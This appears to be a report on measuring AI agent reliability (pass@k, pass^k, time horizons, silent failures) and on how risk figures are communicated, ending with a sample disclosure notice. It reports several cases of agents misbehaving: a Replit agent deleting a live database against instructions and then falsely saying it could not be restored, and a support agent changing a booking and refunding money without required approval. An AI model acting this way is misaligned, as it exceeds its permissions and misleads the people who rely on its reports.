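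The respondents were also developers, who may have seen thousands of runs. Their users haven't, and a five-step limit can give them a very good impression of an agent. A clerk whose office agent has handled hundreds of five-step jobs without trouble hasn't seen what happens at step 50, so those successes may be a poor guide to a general-purpose agent with no such limit. Short workflows are therefore evidence that some developers take task length into account, but they may make it harder for users to learn to do the same.

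Human checking doesn't guarantee that anyone finds out about failures in time, either. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the results. Tests can expose a coding agent's mistake within minutes, but the insurance agent's developers learn of some errors only from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

### From what people do to what they expect

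Users can reasonably delegate a long task without much confidence that the agent will succeed. Suppose a job would take a researcher six hours by hand, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result would take one. Trying the agent first saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six, as long as the researcher notices failures. At OpenAI's October rate of 35% for tasks of this length, each attempt saves about an hour on average. A researcher who delegates such jobs all day may therefore be aware that most attempts will fail.

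OpenAI's researchers seem to be in roughly this position. More than two thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. Yet in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". People can evidently value agents highly without thinking they are dependable. Running several agents at once also makes each failure matter less, because the researcher can carry on with the results that worked.

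Users may supervise an agent closely even when they expect it to succeed. If an agent prepares invoices for 500 customers, and a mistake would take 40 hours to fix while a check takes one hour, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%. Even a user who is 95% sure that the agent got it right should therefore check. Someone who expects the agent to fail half the time might do the same. Fortune reported in September that a few users seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. This hesitation may reflect low expectations, high stakes or uncertainty about how to manage several agents.

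Surveys can measure beliefs directly, but general questions about AI don't show whether people expect an agent to be less reliable on long tasks than on short ones, or by how much. In a survey of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the most cited concern about AI, so it is hard to argue that the public simply assumes AI is dependable. But someone can worry about invented facts in a chatbot's answers and still assume that an agent that booked one trip correctly will book forty correctly.

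The most useful addition to company logs would be the user's estimate, before each long task, of how likely the agent is to finish it without help. OpenAI already estimates the length and outcomes of delegated tasks, so only these forecasts are missing. Users would still choose which tasks to delegate, so the results would apply only to tasks that people think are worth trying. A company could avoid this limitation by asking for forecasts on a random sample of tasks and running the agent on all of them.

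### A deleted database

Incidents attract more attention than any of these figures. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. More than a week into the trial, the agent deleted a live database, although Lemkin had told it not to make changes. It then told him that the data couldn't be restored, which was wrong.

The incident proves that an agent with access to a live database could destroy it despite a written instruction, and that the agent's own account of the damage could be false. Anyone giving an agent similar access had reason to take precautions, such as working on a copy. But we can't infer from the incident how often such things happen, because nobody counted the similar runs in which the database survived, and news reports don't cover uneventful runs. The agent might be safer than a tired employee if it deleted the database in one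 of ten million such runs, but a rate of one in a hundred would make it unusable for most businesses.

A rate needs a denominator, and it matters what the denominator counts. The safety audit described earlier found 65 unsafe actions across 2,518 runs, while Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents on its API and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If those irreversible actions were spread evenly, a 100-action run would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, and most are presumably harmless and wanted by the user, such as sending an email to a customer. But a user who hears "0.8%" may well assume that irreversible actions occur in far fewer than half of long runs.

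A single bad command can delete a database on the first day of a project, so the deletion does not show compounding, even though it happened late in a long project. To show that length mattered, someone would have to compare how often agents run such commands early and late in similar projects.

Lemkin's expectations are just as hard to infer. Lemkin gave the agent access to live data, which suggests trust, but also told it to leave the data alone, which suggests doubt. Lemkin may have correctly thought a deletion very unlikely, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Without a forecast made beforehand and a record of many similar runs, the incident can't show that Lemkin was overconfident, let alone that users in general are.

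## Measures of success and what each tells a user

A developer who has recorded thousands of runs knows far more about an agent than a user who has watched a few. The developer could pass this on in several different figures, which suit different decisions:

| Figure | A decision it can inform | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step accuracy | How often to check work in progress | It depends on what counts as a step, and looks high even when most long tasks fail |
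| Average task success | Which agent to try | The tasks behind the average may be unlike the user's own |
| Success by task length | Whether to delegate a particular job, or only part of it | The times may come from people slower or faster than the user |
| 50% time horizon | Whether agents are catching up with a kind of work | Half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail |
| 80% time horizon | Which jobs to try when someone will check the result | One attempt in five still fails, and the estimate depends on the choice of curve |
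| pass@k | Whether to make several attempts and keep the best | Somebody has to recognise the good attempt |
| pass^k | Whether to rely on the agent for the same job repeatedly | It is too high for a series of different jobs |
| Share of failures that are silent | How carefully to check finished work | A low share can hide a large number of silent failures |
| Share of runs that cause harm | How much access to give the agent | It can count a minor breach and a disaster alike |

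### What counts as a success

All of these figures depend on how success or error is defined. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes 100 everyday tasks modelled on what people ask agents to do, such as matching receipts to a spreadsheet. On most of them, an attempt passes only if it meets every requirement on a list. One task was to recommend a restaurant for a group dinner. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%), but only 152 attempts (29%) passed. Most of the others failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. A user would care about the 98% figure if they only wanted a restaurant, and about the 29% figure if they also had to justify the expense.

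Automated tests can also be too lenient. METR (2025) manually reviewed 15 changes that a coding agent had made to real software and found that none was ready to use, although the agent had often got the main function right. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish each one. A user who wanted to leave the agent unattended would consider all 15 failures, but one who would otherwise have spent three hours on the job might be pleased with them.

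An agent's closing message is a poor basis for grading. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a support agent that tells a traveller it has requested a quiet room when the field for special requests is still empty. ThinkingBox, a benchmark of support work that *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents in full, therefore checks the records the agent leaves behind. According to *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), an agent also fails if it makes the right decision but records it with nonstandard values.

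### One success in k runs, or k out of k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Testers calculate both by running each task several times. Researchers were already using pass@k for code generation, where tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where many customers make the same request and each needs it done correctly.

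In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has to follow the company's policy, and a program compares the final database with the only correct outcome. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. For example, suppose that six of eight attempts at a task succeed. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight attempts. Fifteen of these pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 54%. One pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 96%.

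The gap between the two figures depends on how much the success rate varies between tasks. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its pass@5 is 99.97% (1 − 0.2⁵) and its pass^5 is 33% (0.8⁵). If another agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest, both figures are 80%. Both agents average 80% success, but retrying after a failure will usually work with the first and never with the second. However, a user who has seen the second agent do a task once can count on it for that task.

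Real agents fall in between. Yao and colleagues' original tests of GPT-4o on τ-bench produced the result described earlier, 61% in single runs and 25% over eight. Sierra, the company that made τ-bench, added harder tasks in *τ-knowledge* (2026), set at a simulated bank where agents must search 698 documents to find the right procedure. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* quotes results for the strongest model in the ThinkingBox paper. The table compares the measured pass^k with what it would be if every task were equally hard.

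| Test and model | Success in single runs | Number of runs (k) | pass^k if tasks were equally hard | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o (2024) | 61% | 8 | 2% | 25% |
| Simulated bank, GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 4 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| Simulated bank, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 4 | 2% | 20.6% |
| ThinkingBox, strongest model | 65.4% | 20 | 0.02% | 25.3% |
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | 62.5% | 3 | 24% | 48.8% |

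GPT-6 Astra also completed 75.1% of the ShellBench tasks at least once in three attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the figure would have been 95%. If the 62.5% is the average of the same three attempts, the agent would succeed on another attempt at the same task about 86% of the time after a success and about 23% of the time after a failure. Koc cautions that some of the variation between attempts may come from the grading, because a judge scored each attempt only once.

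Those odds apply to repeating one task. A user who gives the agent three different tasks, drawn at random from the benchmark, should expect all three to succeed 24% of the time (0.625³), however much the tasks vary in difficulty. The measured pass^3 is twice as high because an agent that can do a task once can often do it again. So pass^k is the right figure for an office that has the agent prepare the same report every month, while an office that sends it a different problem every day needs the average success rate raised to the power of the number of problems.

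The choice of agent can also depend on which measure is used. In *ThinkingBox*, Kundu and Milletari (2026) report that 18 models ranked in a different order by average success than by repeatable success. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task has a higher average than one that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and fails on the rest. But the first agent would almost never complete a task 20 times in a row, while the second would do so on 60% of tasks.

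A clean record over many runs is still limited evidence about a single task. Twenty successes out of 20 rule out only failure rates above about 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. A task that fails half the time passes five runs in a row only 3% of the time, but one that fails one time in five does so 33% of the time. The three to five runs that LayerLens suggests are enough to separate stable tasks from "coin flips" can therefore miss less frequent failures. Grading errors also matter more as k increases. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of good runs, a perfect agent scores only 67% on pass^20.

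### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

Small gains in average success can produce large gains in pass^k. *BC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on repairing business software. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the average success rate at fixing bugs rose by 5.3 percentage points and pass^5 rose by 11.9. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task, each extra point of success adds about two points to pass^5 on that task. A larger rise in pass^5 than in average success therefore doesn't show that the model became more consistent than expected from its average success rate.

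*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tries to measure reliability separately from ability. It divides reliability into four dimensions:

- *consistency*, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- *robustness*, or whether it copes with reworded requests, faulty tools and changed data formats
- *predictability*, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- *safety*, or how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are

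The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on the airline tasks in τ-bench. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the formats of tools and data, and asked the agents how confident they were.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, and by less than accuracy did. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. So even if one user's phrasing works, a colleague's phrasing of the same request may not.

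Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the paper scores consistency. A task on which the agent succeeds with frequency p gets (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 20% to 80% on a task scores 0.36 both before and after, although its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 0.03% to 33%. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways, but smaller models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. Most models' scores for coping with tool faults and changed formats were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise. The finding is therefore compatible with users getting much more dependable results than they did two years ago.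 The consistency score is more useful for comparing agents with the same average success rate, such as the two 80% agents in the example above, which would score 0.36 and 1.

Faults in the tests also affect these measures. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. Dropping the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that solves a task but is graded against a wrong answer key appears overconfident. Of the 26 other benchmarks that *ShellBench* (2026) examined, only seven report that at least two people checked every task.

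Models are inconsistent on simple questions too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

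Each of these questions needs one answer and no tools, so the 86% isn't an end-to-end success rate for agents. It probably isn't typical of easy questions either, since Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one leading model had got wrong. The failures may still matter for agents that work by looking at a screen, because those agents rely on vision at nearly every step. Questions that tested vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text questions.

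### Misreadings of the time horizon

A ten-hour horizon is measured in hours of human labour. In its January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR said this does not mean that the agent can work dependably for ten hours, or that it will be busy for that long. An agent usually does the work much faster than a human, so a user who sees it stop after 40 minutes has no reason to think it gave up early. An agent that has been running all night may be stuck on a small job.

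The note also warns against delegating every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours reaches that rate only on tasks of up to six or seven minutes, according to the logistic curve used earlier. Under constant hazard, the limit is about 17 minutes.

METR reads the 80% horizon, which seems the safer measure, off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. A new model that does better than an older one on very long tasks and the same on short ones can therefore have a lower published 80% horizon. Someone choosing an agent for short jobs could wrongly conclude that the new model is worse at them.

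Doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the time it saves users. METR expects that an agent that needs half as many interventions will fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Estimating the time saved would require recording how long people spend writing requests, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the job themselves. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

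METR still considers the horizon a good measure of how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks, as its researchers intended, but thinks differences of 10% or 20% between models mean little. Success rates by task length are easier to use for someone with a particular job to delegate. OpenAI's October estimates of 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours leave much less room for misreading.

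### Silent and harmful failures

How carefully to check an agent's work depends on how often a run that looks finished is wrong. This differs from the share of failures that are silent, meaning that the run looks finished. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks and half of its failures are silent. Out of 100 runs, 95 look finished and five of those are wrong, or one in 19. A weaker agent completes 50% of its tasks, and a fifth of its failures are silent. Out of 100 runs, 60 look finished and ten of those are wrong, or one in six. The weaker agent's finished work needs more checking, even though a smaller share of its failures are silent.

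People can also disagree about whether a run succeeded. Kundu and Milletari describe a traveller who asked a support agent to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, closed the ticket and told the traveller that the change was done. A customer satisfaction survey would have counted those 15 runs as successes. After further training on other tasks, the model left the booking alone in all 20 attempts. Of 507 benchmark tasks, the number it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

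For harm, Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports safety failures in 15.7% of attempts. Its tasks include phishing attempts and other traps, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower. A single percentage doesn't separate serious harm from trivial harm, and a score weighted by severity can also hide the difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* multiplies the share of runs with a violation by the violations' average severity, then subtracts the result from one. An agent that leaks private data (severity 1, the maximum) in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor breach (severity 0.25) in 4% of runs. The paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging can conceal rare disasters.

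Someone deciding whether an agent may spend money needs to know which rules it breaks. In the paper's airline tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Newer models committed fewer violations, and serious violations were rare.

### The agent's own estimate

A user could ask the agent how likely it is to have succeeded, instead of relying on published averages. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, agents rated their confidence after finishing each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones, and Claude models did especially well.

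Good calibration alone isn't enough to show a user which results to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated. But if a user has time to check only 30 of its 100 results, the confidence ratings don't help the user choose which ones, and the user will find about nine of the 30 failures. If the agent always rated its failures lower than its successes, the user could find all 30 by checking the lowest-rated results.

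The paper measures this ability, called *discrimination*, by pairing successes with failures and counting how often the success has the higher confidence rating. Random ratings would score 50%. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Users can therefore trust a recent agent's average confidence somewhat more than its confidence in a particular result, at least on open-ended research.

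These ratings also come too late to help users decide whether to delegate. An agent that has finished a task has a record of which tools failed and how often it restarted. A forecast would have to anticipate those problems, and accurate ratings afterwards don't show that an agent can do that. The ratings may also miss the mistake that matters. If the agent overlooked that the flight to Lisbon lands a day later, its rating won't reflect the error in the hotel booking.

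A developer could make an agent's self-ratings more useful by publishing how often the agent was right at each level of confidence on tasks like the user's. If results rated 90% were right only 75% of the time, the user could treat a 90% rating as a 75% chance of being right.

### What developers disclose

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) finds that several widely used agent benchmarks report success only in single runs under ideal conditions. ShellBench, ThinkingBox and Sierra's bank tasks all report repeated runs, so the practice is changing, at least among benchmarks that set out to test reliability. A buyer can't work out pass^k from a single-run average. With an average of 80%, pass^5 could be anywhere from 33% to 80%.

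Older industries set explicit limits on failure. Aircraft certification, for example, aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this through flights alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, so engineers also analyse how each part can fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* explains that this approach doesn't yet transfer to agents because people disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list in advance the requests and websites an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. The paper recommends that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into regular use. These minimums would be higher for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person approves, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time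 may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

When its rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require these systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers will have to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The article doesn't prescribe a metric, so unless technical standards narrow the choice, a provider could presumably declare average success in single runs and leave out repeated runs, task length and silent failures. An agent that only books business trips wouldn't normally be classed as high-risk.

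## Experiments on reporting accumulating risk

Publishing a better figure helps only if users understand what it means for a long task. Researchers have studied a similar problem with car accidents, floods and infections, where people repeatedly face a small risk. They have compared telling people the risk of a single exposure with telling them the total risk over many exposures. Some experiments measured whether people understood the risk better, and others measured only whether they worried more or chose differently.

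### Seat belts

In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why so few American motorists wore seat belts. They estimated that one car trip in 100,000 ended in a disabling injury and one in 3.5 million in a death. People tend to ignore risks this small. In the researchers' earlier farm-management game, 73% of players insured against a loss with a 25% chance of happening. Only 33% insured against a loss with a 0.2% chance, although it was 125 times as large and would have meant losing the farm. Every safe trip without a belt also seems to confirm that the belt was unnecessary.

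Over 50 years of driving, the average American would make about 40,000 trips. If accidents are independent, that means a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury and a 1% chance of death. Slovic and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper. They showed 41 people the odds for one trip and 38 the odds for 40,000 trips. In the one-trip group, 10% expected the information to change their seat belt use, while 39% of the 40,000-trip group expected to wear seat belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the one-trip group and 78% in the 40,000-trip group. With so few participants, the true gaps could be about 20 percentage points larger or smaller.

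The two groups also read different arguments. The one-trip group read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was "quite important", so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the numbers. It also measured only what people said they would do, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that the new attitudes would survive thousands of safe trips.

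A developer could likewise report an agent's risk of error over a whole task rather than per step. An error rate of 0.1% per step sounds negligible, but over 1,000 steps it gives a 63% chance of at least one error, if errors are independent.

### Floods and infections

Later research on floods tested the numbers separately from the arguments. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found in two studies that people perceived more danger when told the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, than over one year. A student project in India repeated the comparison with earthquakes and got the same result. A 26% chance in 30 years seemed riskier than a 1% chance in one year, although both figures describe the same hazard.

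*Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices* (De La Maza, Davis and colleagues, 2019) also examined how accurately people judge cumulative risk. One group of participants severely underestimated the total risk of flooding, and the other moderately overestimated it. Telling participants the total risk improved both their estimates and their choices about insurance. This is the best evidence in this section for giving users an agent's success rate on whole tasks. It also suggests giving them a number and not just a warning, because a warning would make people who already overestimate the risk less accurate.

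Other experiments tested whether the effect on choices lasts. In each round, participants decided whether to insure an imaginary house that had a 1% chance of flooding, and a few participants, chosen by lottery, received real money based on their choices. In four experiments, each with more than 1,000 people, those who saw the risk as a 26% chance over 30 years were 6 to 17 percentage points more likely to buy insurance in the first round than those who saw it as a 1% chance for one year. The effect was smallest among residents of flood-prone counties, 72% of whom bought insurance even when shown the one-year figure. The difference generally lasted through 15 rounds, although participants learned after each round whether a flood had happened.

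However, these choices are weak evidence of understanding. A 5% chance over five years raised purchases about as much as an 87% chance over 200 years. The longer period also had about the same effect when insurance cost nearly three times the expected loss, a price many careful buyers would refuse. When one experiment showed the one-year and 30-year figures together, purchases seemed to fall between the levels for each figure alone. Some people had apparently misread the 30-year figure, though others found it useful alongside the annual one.

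Reporting a risk can also make people less cautious. In two studies of sexually transmitted infections, people who read about the risk of chlamydia could feel less at risk and less inclined to protect themselves, whether the figure covered a single encounter or many. Neither kind of figure had an effect for HIV. People may have expected the risk of chlamydia to be higher, so the true figure reassured them. Seeing an agent's success rate could likewise encourage a distrustful user to delegate more, which would be good if the user had been too pessimistic.

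In *Efficient and Effective?*, Bell and Tobin (2007) surveyed a flood-prone Texas town to compare four descriptions of the same flood risk: a "100-year flood", a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years, and a map. They found that the descriptions people understood best were not necessarily the most persuasive, and that the 26% wording had potential problems. According to a summary by Focus on Floods, the 1% wording conveyed uncertainty better than "100-year flood" but did less to encourage people to prepare. Bell and Tobin call their study preliminary, but it is a reason to test a notice by asking people what it means as well as counting how many change their behaviour.

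### Counts, pictures and multiplication

Medical communicators often use *natural frequencies*, which are counts such as "37 of 100 runs succeeded". For agents, an advantage of counts is that they make clear what was counted, while "Marlow is 99% accurate" could refer to steps, answers or whole tasks. Bell and Tobin also found that people preferred concrete references in descriptions of risk, which fits with using counts but doesn't show that counts lead to better forecasts.

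An *icon array* shows such a count as a picture, for example a grid of 100 small figures with 37 coloured in. It might help users who struggle with percentages, but pictures don't reliably change how people see a risk. In the earthquake project, a graphical display made no significant difference to perceived risk.

Most of the research on these formats comes from other fields. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025) surveys earlier reviews of risk communication. It found that most of the reviews concerned health, that the studies came disproportionately from North America and Europe, and that even scientific experts vary in how well they understand probabilities. A format that helps patients compare two treatments may not help an office manager judge whether an agent can finish an afternoon's work.

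The wording of a count matters too. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) warns that many people hear "once every hundred years" as a schedule and assume that a second flood won't soon follow the first. In one of the insurance experiments, purchases dipped after round five among people who had seen the five-year risk, and after round ten among those who had seen the ten-year risk. Some seemed to think the danger had passed. "Marlow fails one task in ten" could similarly lead readers to expect nine safe tasks after each failure. "Of 100 tasks we tested, Marlow failed ten" gives less of an impression that failures come at regular intervals.

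Another approach is to teach people to multiply probabilities. A statistics course doesn't seem to be enough, since most of the Basel students who overestimated the probability of compound events had taken one. Showing students their own estimates for the separate events helped much more. But for agents, even correct multiplication can give the wrong answer, as it did for GPT-5.5 in *APIFlow-Bench*. Developers who have measured success on long tasks should report the result so that users don't have to calculate it.

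Multiplication is more useful for a batch of separate jobs, but even then software can do the sum.

### Telling people about an AI's limits

Experiments with AI systems suggest that information given in advance has modest effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas of the image that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimates earned a bonus.

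Beforehand, some participants saw no example predictions, and others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. Another group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal, even though the skin was the same. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the limitation affected people's judgments of individual predictions, but it did not affect their overall trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between the groups. In some analyses but not others, it also affected how closely their judgments matched the AI's performance.

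Ventura and colleagues conclude that the images people saw mattered more than the introduction they read. The set of 15 images explained about 33% of the variation in how far people's estimates of the AI's accuracy were from the truth, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But part of this gap comes from the measure. If everyone had guessed 72% and the AI had been right on 60% of one set and 75% of another, the errors would have been 12 points and three points even though nobody had responded to the images. The gap was much smaller for the estimates themselves, where the images explained 6.8% of the variation and the introduction explained a further 5.0%.

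The researchers found no evidence that people's judgments became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, because the participants, like the students without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, never learned which predictions were right.

People may also see a trend in a system that hasn't changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) kept a simulated system's accuracy constant in three experiments. Participants thought the system was getting worse when it identified objects in pictures and better when it sorted texts by topic. People who corrected the boxes drawn around objects also rated the system as less accurate than people who only marked each answer right or wrong. Someone who corrects an agent all day might therefore come to underrate it. A published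 success rate would give that user something to compare with their impression, although these experiments didn't test whether it would change their mind.

### A sample notice

OpenAI's estimates show that a developer can report success by task length, though they cover work that its own researchers delegated. A notice for customers would need more detail. The example below is for Marlow, a fictional office agent, and its figures are invented.

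> How often does Marlow finish the job?
>
> In October 2026, we tested version 3 of Marlow on 300 different office tasks. It tried each task once, without help.

| Time an experienced office worker would need | Done correctly | Marlow stopped or reported a problem | Marlow reported success, but the result was wrong | Likely success rate on similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | 92 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 85% to 96% |
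| About 1 hour | 74 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 65% to 82% |
| About 4 hours | 41 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 32% to 51% |

> The tasks were travel bookings, expense claims, spreadsheets and short reports, all in English. Two people checked every result. We did not test legal documents or tasks that involve phone calls. If you give Marlow ten different 10-minute tasks, it has about a 43% chance of getting all ten right.

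The notice gives results for whole tasks because De La Maza and colleagues found that stating a total outright improved people's estimates. It separates them by three task lengths because a single average, 69%, would be much too high for four-hour tasks and too low for ten-minute ones. The flood experiments didn't test whether users would choose the right row of a table. Users might also misread the 41% as a prediction that Marlow will finish 41% of a four-hour job.

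The last line of the notice applies the same finding to batches of jobs. The 43% is 0.92 to the tenth power, and it is much less certain than it looks, because the range of 85% to 96% for one task becomes roughly 20% to 66% for ten. A longer version of the notice should include this wider range.

The ranges show how much the results could vary by chance if the developer tested another 100 tasks of the same kind. They help readers distinguish a large test from a small one with a similar percentage. Eight successes in 20 four-hour tasks would also be about 40%, but the range would be 22% to 61%. None of the experiments above tested whether ranges improve users' forecasts, so the case for including them is statistical. Some readers may think a range means that Marlow's performance varies from day to day.

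Ventura and colleagues provide some support for the list of tasks. They found that disclosing a specific weakness affected how people judged particular cases, so "we did not test phone calls" is probably more useful than "Marlow can make mistakes". However, the effect was inconsistent, and participants were judging single predictions about skin.

The column for false reports of success counts the failures that users are least likely to discover. Marlow reported success on 95 of the ten-minute tasks, and three of those results were wrong. It reported success on 65 of the four-hour tasks, and 24 were wrong, so long tasks need much more careful checking. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that users need a count of these hidden failures, but they didn't test one. Such a count also doesn't show which results are wrong.

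The notice does not advise users to be careful, because in the seat-belt experiment such advice made it impossible to isolate the effect of the numbers. A user may also have good reasons to delegate a job that Marlow will probably fail. A trial of the notice should therefore measure whether users' forecasts become more accurate. Counting only how many people stop delegating long tasks would give the highest score to a notice that frightened everyone.

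### Objections to the notice

Many users might never read the notice, or might forget it after a few successes. Ventura and colleagues cite controlled studies in which the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than the accuracy they were told. Experience with Marlow would also be misleading, because a user who doesn't check the results would see it apparently finish 65 of 100 four-hour tasks and could conclude that the notice's figure of 41 was too pessimistic. The insurance experiments are more encouraging, since the 30-year figure still affected choices after 15 rounds. But their participants had little else to think about, and they always found out when a flood had happened.

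The developer could show only the relevant row when a user delegates a task, and could ask the user for a forecast before showing it. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to rely too heavily on an AI's advice if they have to commit to their own judgment before seeing it. Asking for a forecast might work similarly, though this would be a different use of the idea.

Some protection shouldn't depend on the user reading anything. Slovic and colleagues thought that if persuasion failed, only strictly enforced laws or devices such as air bags might protect most motorists. Similar protection for an agent's user could come from having the agent work on a test copy of a database, or make only bookings that the user can cancel for free.

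A second objection is that users' tasks differ from the tasks in the test. The ranges in the notice don't allow for this, so Marlow could succeed on far fewer than 32% of four-hour tasks in an office with unusual software. Users may also pick the wrong row. An expert who could do a job in half an hour might need to look at the four-hour row, since METR's outside contractors took many times as long as maintainers did on the same work. Brief descriptions of typical tasks at each length would probably make this mistake rarer.

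Testing the agent on the organisation's own work partly solves the problem. If Marlow completed 22 of 30 typical one-hour jobs, its likely success rate would be between 56% and 86%. This range is wider than the developer's 65% to 82%, but it applies to the work the organisation would give Marlow. The organisation would have to choose the 30 jobs before seeing any results, and include some that it doubts Marlow can do.

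Finally, the figures would soon be out of date. At the pace METR reports, Marlow's time horizon would double in about 3.6 months, and it would then do about as well on four-hour tasks as it does today on two-hour ones. A logistic curve through the notice's figures for one and four hours gives a success rate of about 58% for two-hour tasks today, so the notice's four-hour figure could be 17 percentage points too low in less than four months. The developer should therefore repeat the test for each major version and print the version and date with the results.

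If agents keep improving, an old notice would usually overstate the risk. But a new version can be better on average and worse at a particular job, and an agent that succeeds more often may also report success on a larger share of its failures. Suppose a later version completed 60 of the 100 four-hour tasks and reported success on 35 of the 40 it failed. Its success rate would be much higher than before, but 35 of the 95 results that looked finished would be wrong, almost the same share as in the old notice.
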